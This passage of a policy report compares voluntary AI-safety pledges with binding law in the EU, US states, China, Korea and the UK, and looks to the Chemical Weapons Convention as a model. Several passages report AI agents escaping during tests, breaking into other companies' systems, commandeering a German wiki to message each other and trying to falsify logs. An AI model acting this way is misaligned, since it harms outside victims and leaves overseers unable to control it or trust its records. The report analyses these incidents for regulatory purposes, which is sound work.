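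In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former negotiator for the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), the government body that reviews foreign investments for security risks, examined the pact's wording. The signatories wrote that "we believe each company should implement" the four layers. The negotiator argued that a government lawyer would immediately strike out "believe" and "should" because nobody can show that a company has breached them. The negotiator found a firm "will" only near the end, where the companies promise they "will meet regularly" to establish standards and best practices.

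The signatories wrote that each of their companies is "committed to doing this" (having an independent auditor), whether or not the law requires it. A critic could fairly fault a company that had no auditor a year later, but for little else, because the signatories left almost everything about the auditor open. A company can choose and pay its own auditor. Mondaq notes that the signatories did not specify who qualifies as independent, what an auditor should test, or whether anyone outside the company will see the results.

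The Accord covers none of the first half of the sample duty and only part of the second. A company whose agents broke into a hospital's servers would not have promised to tell a government about it, within 72 hours or at all. The company does agree to let in an outside evaluator, but on terms it sets itself.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding". CNA's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* quotes Elon Musk of xAI, who said the executives had more or less agreed to "grading each other's homework". It also quotes the French lawyer Eric Barbry, who asked who would punish a company that failed to comply, but thought companies could not simply ignore such a code while calls for regulation were growing.

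The White House has since added deadlines. On 3 December officials met the six companies, with SpaceX representing xAI, and announced that each would form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The companies committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By the same day they "will aim to" have a board committee meet to review compliance. These deadlines make the Accord easier to check, but the auditor is due before the standards, so an auditor who starts on time may spend a month without any minimum standards to audit against.

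The signatories also allowed for legislation, writing that "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." They seem to have understood this differently. Basu reported that Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the Accord "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, treated the companies' acceptance of responsibility as the achievement. The administration's view may become clearer around 1 February 2027. Its new interagency task force on AI, the Super Intelligence Force, has 120 days from its creation on 4 October to report on risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

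### How a pledge can gain legal force

A legislature can turn a pledge into a duty by requiring companies to follow what they have published. California's SB 53 does this for safety frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues found it legally unclear what would count as a violation. A vague framework is also hard to violate, because a company that has written only that it "may consider" pausing training can continue training without violating it.

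Consumer law can apply without any new statute. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it has long treated broken privacy promises as deception. In 2011 it accused Facebook of breaking such promises, and Facebook settled by accepting an order that governed its future conduct. In 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. Facebook paid no fine in 2011 because the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind.

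The FTC has used the same power against companies that sell AI products. In September 2024 it announced five cases, including one against DoNotPay, which had advertised its chatbot as a "robot lawyer" and agreed to pay $193,000. The agency also began investigating OpenAI in 2023, partly over possible deception about privacy and data security, but this does not appear to have led to charges. No regulator seems to have penalised a frontier developer for breaking a pledge to test a model or to pause. Families have sued OpenAI and Google over suicides they blame on chatbots, but those claims mainly concern the harm itself.

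Consumer law punishes a company for misleading people, and a company that openly withdraws a promise before breaking it has misled nobody. The developers that rewrote their pause pledges would therefore have a good defence.

Contracts can be much stricter than pledges, because either side can sue to enforce them. A government that buys AI services can demand testing, incident reports and access for its inspectors, and can stop paying if it doesn't get them. CFIUS also negotiates binding agreements with companies as a condition of clearing foreign investments, and by law these must be effective, verifiable and enforceable. It can do this only when it has such an investment to review. But a government can also use its buying power to seek fewer safety limits. The Future of Life Institute recounts that Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract after it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model,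 which it feared could extend to autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

Securities law forbids companies from misleading investors about matters that would affect their decisions. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, fined two investment firms, neither of them a frontier developer, a total of $400,000 for exaggerating their use of AI. The same rules already apply to Google, Meta and Nvidia because their shares trade publicly. They will matter more for Anthropic as it goes public, because anyone who buys its shares could sue if it had described safety practices it did not follow.

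But a company can satisfy securities law just by being candid about its risks. Basu notes that Anthropic warned investors in its draft prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The warning makes it hard for investors who read it to complain later that they were not told, but it does not oblige Anthropic to make anything safer. If an escaped agent damaged people's computers, they could not sue under these rules unless they had also bought the company's shares.

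### Why companies cannot easily hold back together

A developer that slows down alone may lose ground to its rivals. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have said they support the option of pausing frontier development, but the Future of Life Institute found that they attach heavy conditions. Companies in several countries, including the United States and China, would have to stop at the same time on terms everyone could verify, and none of the three has offered to go first.

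American antitrust law makes even the domestic part of such a bargain risky. It forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and customers who lose money because of one can sue for three times their losses. On 18 September 2026, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting an AI slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

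The subscribers will probably struggle if they can cite only public statements. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs have had to allege facts that suggest an actual agreement, and executives who say similar things in interviews haven't necessarily agreed on anything. A real agreement to delay training would be much harder to defend. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the defence and said that the argument should be made to Congress.

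Encouragement from the White House would not necessarily protect the companies either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies that had propped up the price of gasoline pointed out that federal officials had known of their scheme. The Court held that this gave them no immunity, because Congress had set a procedure for obtaining it and the companies had not followed it. The companies that signed the Accord face less legal risk as long as their regular meetings deal with how to test models, because courts usually tolerate joint technical standards unless competitors use them to shut out rivals or limit supply. The risk would be greater if they discussed when to train or release the next model.

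Amodei has asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman of OpenAI has said that safety work need not wait for one. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the question, and most who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. An exemption is risky because a handful of dominant companies could agree to release products more slowly and charge more for them, and outsiders would find it hard to tell a safety measure from a cartel. Guidance, however, does not bind judges or stop private customers from suing.

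The Defense Production Act already gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they act under a voluntary agreement that the government has approved and supervises. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this provision in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. A law requiring the delay would be simpler than such an agreement, because companies that obey the same statute have not conspired with each other.

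On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic, acting alone, had delayed pretraining its next model (the first and largest stage of training) by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research would continue in the meantime. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the effect in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), with a median estimate that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days.

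Estimates like this depend heavily on guesses about how fast each company is moving. Even if the true figure were four times higher, a six-week delay would give the world less than two extra weeks. The delay may still be worthwhile for Anthropic's own security, and the company has at least carried it out rather than only promised it.

### Speed, expertise and a draft for later law

The best argument for pledges is that they are already in place. The Accord went from a White House dinner to dated milestones in nine weeks, while the Framework Convention still needs ratifications more than two years after it opened for signature. Companies also know their own systems better than regulators do, and a detailed rule about how to build a model could be out of date before it took effect. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *What the Headlines Get Wrong About Trump's AI Plan* accepts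 that industry-led standards could evolve faster than formal rulemaking.

Pledges can also become the basis for law. The safety frameworks began as voluntary documents, and within two years of Seoul both the EU and California had written them into their rules. Companies had already shown legislators what was feasible, and they found it harder to object to a duty they had publicly accepted. Mondaq suggests the Accord could develop the same way, with regulators setting minimum standards for auditors and leaving much of the technical detail to companies and evaluators.

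The centre objects that a few chief executives could abandon standards of this kind on a whim, and the retreat from the pause pledges shows that the worry is realistic. Pledges can also reduce the pressure for a law if politicians treat them as sufficient.

If Congress codified the four layers, it would have to decide who may act as an auditor, whether a regulator sees the auditor's report, and what happens when a board reads the report and releases the model anyway.

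## National and regional laws that bind AI developers

Congress has not turned any of these pledges into law, but the EU, California, China and South Korea already place binding duties on AI developers under their own laws. New York and Illinois will do the same from 1 January 2027. None of these laws was passed to carry out a treaty. The European Commission proposed the EU's law in April 2021, more than three years before the Framework Convention opened for signature, and the US Constitution bars states from making treaties.

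Non-binding texts influenced the drafting of these laws. Notably, the OECD's definition of AI influenced drafting in the EU, and the Seoul pledges on safety frameworks influenced it in both the EU and California.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Most of the AI Act regulates particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. A separate chapter regulates general-purpose models and places its strictest duties on companies whose models pose "systemic risk". These models are at least as capable as the most advanced ones, so a failure could do harm across the EU.

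Regulators can't easily measure the capabilities of a model that is still being trained, so the Act uses the amount of computation as a stand-in. It presumes systemic risk once a company has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) to train a model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the company must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching this threshold or learning that it will. The company can argue that its model is less capable than expected for that amount of computation, but its duties continue unless the Commission agrees. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

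A company training a model on 100,000 chips, each averaging 400 trillion operations a second, would pass the EU threshold in about three days and California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about a month. Both thresholds are only rough guides to a model's capability, because developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same amount of computation. A new model just below a threshold may outperform an older one above it.

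Once a model counts as posing systemic risk, the company providing it must meet the duties in Article 55 of the Act, the text of which is reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*. The company must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and must assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, release and use. It must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", and protect the model and the computers it runs on against theft and attack. These duties apply to any company that places such a model on the EU market, whether it is American or European.

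Article 55 is looser than the sample duty on both points. It sets no deadline in hours for reporting an incident, and the recital that explains the duty to evaluate allows "internal or independent external testing", so a company can test its own model. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists in Lisbon in November that companies with very capable models have to use external experts. She described this as an obligation under the Act, but it appears much more clearly in the code of practice.

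Independent experts drafted that code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its signatories agree to bring in outside evaluators unless a model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed, or they cannot find qualified evaluators. They also accept deadlines for a first incident report, which range from two days after learning of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. The deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach is five days. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

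Signing the code is voluntary, but Article 55 binds a company whether or not it signs. A signatory can cite the code as evidence that it complies, while a company that refuses to sign must persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate, which is probably more work. The code has more force than the White House pledges had because a company that abandons it must still satisfy a regulator.

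According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit therefore applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company also risks a fine if it gives the Commission misleading information or refuses access to a model. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase any fine.

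These duties have applied to companies since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. For models already on the market when the duties began, companies have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

*Article 93* now lets the European Commission ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The article uses the word "request", but the Commission can fine a company that does not comply.

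In July, the European Commission also adopted detailed procedures for itself in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). It can demand access to a model's weights and source code, and to everything the company's own employees can reach. It can make the company switch off logging so that the company cannot watch what the evaluators do. It can send in independent experts after checking whether they have had contracts with the company or any other developer in at least the previous 12 months. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is prima facie evidence of a breach.

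This is a stronger version of the second half of the sample duty, because the Commission rather than the company sets the terms on which outside evaluators enter. But the Commission also decides whether to send them, so a developer could release many models without a visit from an outside evaluator.

### Enforcement in the EU so far

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information within weeks of gaining its powers. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of questions, about safety, security and external evaluation, went to some of the most advanced developers. According to Mondaq, the other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.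 The requests followed the summer's intrusions, and a Commission spokesman said on 1 September that the Commission was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026).

The Commission later asked those two companies specific questions about the intrusions. Virkkunen said in Lisbon that both had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. She said this was because companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. ECO reported that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press.

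OpenAI also filed a report about a dormant German wiki that its agents had taken over and used to pass messages to each other. The incident happened in the spring, but the Commission would not say when OpenAI reported it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. If OpenAI took months to report it, the Commission would have to argue over what counts as "undue delay", whereas a 72-hour deadline would leave only its starting point open to dispute.

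On 4 December 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies, possibly that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson would confirm only that it was assessing the companies' replies. So the Commission had not yet opened a formal case over the intrusions or imposed a fine for them.

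The Commission may also move slowly by choice. On its help page about the August changes, it describes informal compliance dialogues as its "first tool of choice", and it keeps its formal powers for cases these talks cannot resolve. It has a small staff, too; Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 people when enforcement began. Bloomberg noted that formal cases could worsen relations with the United States, because President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms.

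### Whether the EU Act covers internal testing

The Commission's first big case may depend on whether the Act applied to the intrusions. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model has a similar exclusion, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out. The escapes at OpenAI and Anthropic happened during tests. Lawyers were already disputing the Act's reach in October (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

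The Commission can reasonably reply that Article 55 covers risks that stem from "the development" of a model, which would make little sense if nothing before release counted. A company must also notify the Commission while it is still training a model. Recital 97 exempts some purely internal uses of ordinary general-purpose models but adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) repeats this point. People familiar with the planned cases told Bloomberg that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

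However, a recital helps judges interpret an article but cannot override it. The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and neither company intended its agents to get out.

The Commission's argument looks strongest if the escaped model, or one closely based on it, was already on sale in the EU or later went on sale there, and weakest if the company used the model only for its own research. The Commission's guidelines treat internal use as placing a model on the market if the use is essential to a product or service for others, or affects the rights of people in the EU. A developer that relied on an unreleased model to run its public chatbot might therefore be covered. The guidelines are not binding, however, and only the Court of Justice can settle the question.

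### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus. The duties on frontier developers and the Commission's power to enforce them stayed on schedule, though press coverage often described the amendment as a delay to the whole Act.

The EU postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI. Companies that sell software for purposes such as recruitment, credit scoring or education now have until 2 December 2027 to meet them, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Those that build AI into regulated products such as medical devices and lifts have until 2 August 2028. The legislators blamed late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

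Since 2 August 2026, companies have had to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. Companies whose generative systems were already on the market by then had four extra months, until 2 December, to add machine-readable marks showing that the output is artificial. Since 2 December, the Omnibus has also banned anyone from selling or using AI systems in the EU that generate non-consensual intimate images, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

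### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, was the first American law aimed at frontier developers. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. SB 53 has no such requirement and relies mainly on disclosure.

SB 53 applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, but most of its duties apply only to those that also had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. These larger companies must publish and follow a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. For each new model, they must report how much they used outside evaluators, though they do not have to use any. The law also protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks.

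Every frontier developer, large or small, must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. This duty is narrower than the sample duty it resembles because the law defines an incident narrowly. Two of the definition's four categories require a death or injury. A third covers harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning an event that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

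The Hugging Face breach seems to fit none of these categories, except possibly the last, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. The agents did try to falsify logs, which gives some reason to think this category applies. But a developer could reasonably conclude that California law did not require it to report hundreds of agents breaking into another company.

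New York's RAISE Act will apply from 1 January 2027. The legislature first passed a bill that forbade companies to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and the amended version, which mostly follows California's law, dropped that prohibition. It still requires large developers to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that one has happened, a shorter deadline than California's. New York is also setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee these companies.

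Illinois followed in July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the law's definitions and thresholds as close to those of the other two states. Companies will have 72 hours to report certain incidents, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Most of the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

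Unlike the other two states, Illinois will also require large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance, starting on 1 January 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). This requirement is similar to the external audit that six companies accepted in the White House Accord, but it is binding in Illinois. However, an auditor can check whether a company has followed its own framework without independently testing the model, and a company with a vague framework may pass easily.

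From January, two American states will impose much of the first half of the sample duty, including its 72-hour limit, although no treaty required them to. In New York, the 72 hours start only when the company itself determines that it has something to report, which favours companies that don't look for problems. Virkkunen's remark about companies losing track of their agents suggests that this is a practical worry.

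The state penalties are small for companies of this size. California can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois can seek the same amounts, but only its attorney general can enforce the law, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. A company with annual revenue of $30 billion takes in $1 million about every 18 minutes. Under the AI Act, it could be fined $900 million, or 11 days' revenue. A state lawsuit would also bring bad publicity and might force the company to hand over internal documents, which some executives may fear more than the fine.

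Virkkunen said in November that several American states were also investigating the summer's incidents. Even if California or New York finds a breach, these laws do not allow either state to order a company to withdraw a model.

The state laws are more useful for regulating companies' internal use of AI models than their penalties suggest. California's SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to cover catastrophic risks from using a model internally, including the risk that the model gets around human oversight. The developer must also send the state a summary of its assessments of those risks, normally every three months. California's law therefore covers internal use more clearly than EU law does.

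### Federal orders and bills

The federal government has no comparable law. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, which called for the voluntary review scheme, addresses the cybersecurity risks of frontier models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

The order sets up a classified process for measuring what models can do in cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". According to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, officials had until 1 August to design a scheme in which a developer may let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it.

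Thirty days with an unreleased model could be very useful to skilled government testers. But a developer could decline if it found the timing awkward, and the government would then need another power to stop a release, such as the export controls it used against Anthropic ten days later.

Two days after the order, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. Four other members, two from each party, joined in releasing the 269-page draft, according to Roll Call (2026). The draft would require large developers to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks, report incidents to federal and state regulators, and submit to third-party audits. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Trahan's office, describes this as making the leading state rules national. The Secretary of Commerce could set minimum quality standards,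 and companies that failed to comply could face civil penalties and injunctions.

The injunctions could matter more than the penalties because a federal court could order a company to comply, and executives who ignored the order would risk being held in contempt. Minimum standards would also help prevent the vague frameworks that weaken the state laws.

The Great American AI Act was still a discussion draft that nobody had formally introduced when DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) appeared. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a tougher bill. It would require developers to put advanced models through a Department of Energy testing programme before release, and would fine those that refuse at least $1 million a day. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to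 reintroduce it.

### Whether federal law should override the states

The most disputed provision in the draft Great American AI Act would also suspend state laws on AI development for three years. Congress can generally override state law on subjects within its powers, which is called pre-emption, but a president cannot do so by executive order alone. In December 2025, Trump instead told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked for legislation to pre-empt them.

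Supporters of pre-emption argue that a developer sells the same model in every state, so if each state sets its own tests and deadlines, the company has to satisfy all of them. In practice, they argue, the strictest large state then sets policy for people elsewhere who never voted for its legislators. Obernolte and Trahan argue for a uniform national standard, and Levi and colleagues describe an "emerging patchwork" of state laws.

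State laws for frontier developers are fairly consistent so far. California, New York and Illinois use the same basic template, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) concludes that the three have created "what is essentially a national framework" without federal action. A company that meets the shortest deadline and hires the auditor Illinois requires will mostly satisfy the other two states' laws. The objection to a patchwork of state laws is stronger for laws on chatbots, hiring and other uses of AI, which differ much more. Illinois accepted similar reasoning when it stopped its own cities from regulating AI.

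Opponents fear that Congress will remove state duties and put little or nothing in their place. That fear was realistic in 2025, when Republicans proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws without any federal safety duties to replace them. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. The new draft is a more serious offer because it includes federal duties, but a House Democratic commission on AI criticised it as inadequate to the scale of the problem, according to McGuireWoods (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the draft's requirements with the state laws it would restrict.

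If Congress set a minimum, the federal duties would apply in every state and California could still add to them. If it set a maximum, states could not add duties of their own when a new kind of incident exposed a gap, and AI could change a lot in three years. California's law already includes a milder option, which lets state officials accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule if it is at least as strict as their own.

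For the planned warning channel with China to work, someone in Washington must learn of an incident quickly, but a report that a developer files with New York's financial regulator may not reach the White House in time. This is a good argument for a federal reporting law, but a weaker one for also suspending the state laws.

### China, South Korea and the United Kingdom

China regulates AI mainly through measures issued by government agencies. Under its 2023 measures on generative AI, a company that offers the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. Regulators can order a company to suspend a service. The assessment deals heavily with political content and illegal speech, so a model with strong hacking abilities could still pass.

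The 2023 measures do not apply to a company that develops a model without offering it to the public in China. Since November 2025, separate rules have required network operators to report the more serious cybersecurity incidents, in most cases within four hours. That deadline is much shorter than the one in the sample duty, but officials wrote the rules for attacks and failures on an operator's own network, so they may not cover an AI agent that breaks into someone else's. China developed all these rules for domestic reasons, mainly the Communist Party's concern with controlling information.

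South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies that train advanced models with at least 10²⁶ operations must identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life and have a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents. They must send the results to the science ministry, which can order a company to stop or correct a breach. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. South Korea had co-hosted the 2024 Seoul summit, so its legislators knew the international texts well, but the Act grew out of several years of domestic bills to promote and regulate the industry.

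The United Kingdom hosted the first AI safety summit but has no statute aimed at frontier developers. In July 2024 the government said it would seek to place requirements on companies developing the most powerful models, but it does not appear to have introduced a bill. Its AI Security Institute tests models before release by agreement with the companies. British data protection and computer misuse laws apply to developers as to anyone else, but they do not require developers to give the institute access to their models.

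### Which commitments have become law

International declarations repeatedly include commitments to testing before release, outside evaluation, incident reporting and a means of halting a dangerous model. For the last, the table shows whether a regulator can stop a model, not whether a company has the shutdown mechanism that developers promised in the Paris Call, which it would operate itself. A binding law may contain only part of a commitment.

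| Law, and whom it binds | Testing before release | Outside evaluation | Incident reporting | Regulator's power to halt a model | Models used only inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: companies placing systemic-risk models on the EU market | Binding | Binding if the Commission orders it; otherwise through the voluntary code | Binding, "without undue delay" | Yes | Disputed |
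| California SB 53: large frontier developers, with incident reports from smaller ones too | Binding only to follow the company's own published framework | Disclosure of any use of evaluators | Binding, 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | No | Covered |
| New York RAISE Act: large frontier developers, from January 2027 | Much as in California | Much as in California | Binding, 72 hours | No | Probably covered, as in California |
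| Illinois SB 315: large frontier developers, from January 2027 | Much as in California | Binding yearly audit of compliance, from January 2028 | Binding, 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Civil penalties only | Probably covered, as in California |
| US executive order of June 2026: no company | Voluntary government access | Voluntary, by the government | None | None under the order | Voluntary access before release |
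| China's 2023 measures and cybersecurity rules: public AI services and network operators | Binding for services that could influence opinion | No general duty | Binding for serious cybersecurity incidents | Yes, can suspend a service | Outside the 2023 measures |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act: developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | Binding risk assessment, with no fixed test | No general duty | Binding duty to monitor and respond, with no 72-hour rule | Can order a breach to stop | Unclear |
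| United Kingdom: no frontier statute | Voluntary | Voluntary, by the AI Security Institute | No AI-specific duty | No AI-specific power | No AI-specific duty |

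## How the Chemical Weapons Convention reaches private plants

Unlike AI developers, chemical companies already have duties that began with a treaty. A factory in England or Texas that handles certain chemicals has to file yearly reports and let international inspectors in, because governments agreed to this in the Chemical Weapons Convention. The convention bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. It entered into force on 29 April 1997, has 193 parties, and probably reaches more private companies than any other arms control treaty.

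The inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which cannot fine a company or prosecute its managers. According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), which draws lessons for AI from security agreements, the convention's parties can restrict or suspend a state's rights if it fails to fix a breach. They did this to Syria in 2021. That penalty falls on a government, so a company has to obey the convention only because its own country's law requires it to.

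### What Article VII requires of each party

Article VII of the convention, reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, sets out what each party's national law must contain. Each party must prohibit "natural and legal persons", meaning people and companies, from doing anything on its territory that the convention forbids a state to do. It must back the prohibition with criminal penalties and extend them to its citizens abroad. This extension covers only people, so a company's foreign plants fall mainly under the law of the host country. Each party must also set up a national authority to deal with the OPCW and other parties.

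Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention is much firmer than the Framework Convention, which lets a government address private AI through "other appropriate measures". A government that relied only on a promise from its chemical companies would breach Article VII. The sample duty falls between the two treaties, because it specifies what a state must make developers do but does not require criminal penalties or a national authority.

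The ban itself depends on purpose, so any toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon if someone intends to use it to poison people. In February 2026 five European governments concluded that someone had poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with epibatidine, a toxin first found in a South American frog. In OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), the Director-General recounts replying that a toxin used this way is a chemical weapon, whether it comes from an animal or a laboratory. Epibatidine is not on the convention's lists of monitored chemicals, but the ban covers it anyway, so the negotiators did not have to foresee every poison.

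### Schedules and thresholds

Inspectors can't visit every building that contains toxic chemicals, so the convention sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, by how dangerous they are and how much industry uses them. A fourth category covers plants that make large amounts of other organic chemicals, because their owners could convert some of these plants to make weapons.

The figures below come mainly from UK government's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016), a guide for companies expecting an inspection.

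| Category | Example | Inspection threshold | Minimum notice | Longest inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Nerve agents such as VX | Any declared production facility | 24 hours | No limit |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and a precursor of mustard gas | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes a year, depending on the chemical | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, used to make plastics | 200 tonnes a year | 120 hours | 24 hours |
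| Other chemical production | Many ordinary organic chemicals | 200 tonnes a year | 120 hours | 24 hours |

Companies must declare their activities at much lower quantities than those that make them liable to inspection, so the OPCW knows about many plants that it will never visit. For Schedule 2 chemicals, the declaration thresholds are a tenth of the inspection thresholds, according to UK government guidance (2025). For Schedule 3 chemicals, a plant must declare above 30 tonnes and becomes eligible for inspection above 200 tonnes, according to the treaty text published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

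### One plant, from threshold to inspection

A hypothetical ink factory in the north of England has for years used 800 kg of thiodiglycol annually. This is below the chemical's declaration threshold of 1 tonne, so the factory has declared nothing. It then wins a large order and plans to use 12 tonnes in 2027.

The *Annex on Implementation and Verification* (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site) requires the British government to declare the plan to the OPCW at least 60 days before the year begins. If the factory had won the order halfway through the year, the government would have had to declare the extra use at least five days before it began. According to the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Act annual report 2025*, the company enters its figures in a secure online database and the national authority passes them on. The declaration gives the factory's owner and address, the building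 involved, the quantities and the purpose, including the type of product. Within 90 days after the end of 2027, the government must also declare what the factory actually used.

The factory plans to use 12 tonnes, which is over the inspection threshold, so the OPCW should make a first visit within a year of the first declaration. If the factory had planned to use 3 tonnes, it would only have had paperwork to do. British officials visit before the inspection to explain what will happen. The OPCW picks a date the factory can't predict and gives the government at least 48 hours' notice. The national authority telephones the company as soon as it receives that notice.

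Two to four inspectors usually come, or up to six if they plan to take samples. They land at one of six designated airports, where officials check their passports and compare their sealed equipment with an approved list. The officials must then get the inspectors to the factory within 12 hours. Two civil servants and a technical adviser from Porton Down, the government's defence laboratory, normally stay with them throughout.

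The company first briefs the inspectors for up to three hours, because they know little about how the factory works. The inspectors then follow the thiodiglycol from the delivery bay through the pipes and reaction vessels to the waste tanks, and compare the company's records with its declaration. They check whether the figures are right and whether any of the chemical has been diverted. They also look for Schedule 1 chemicals, which should not be there, and may take samples to check.

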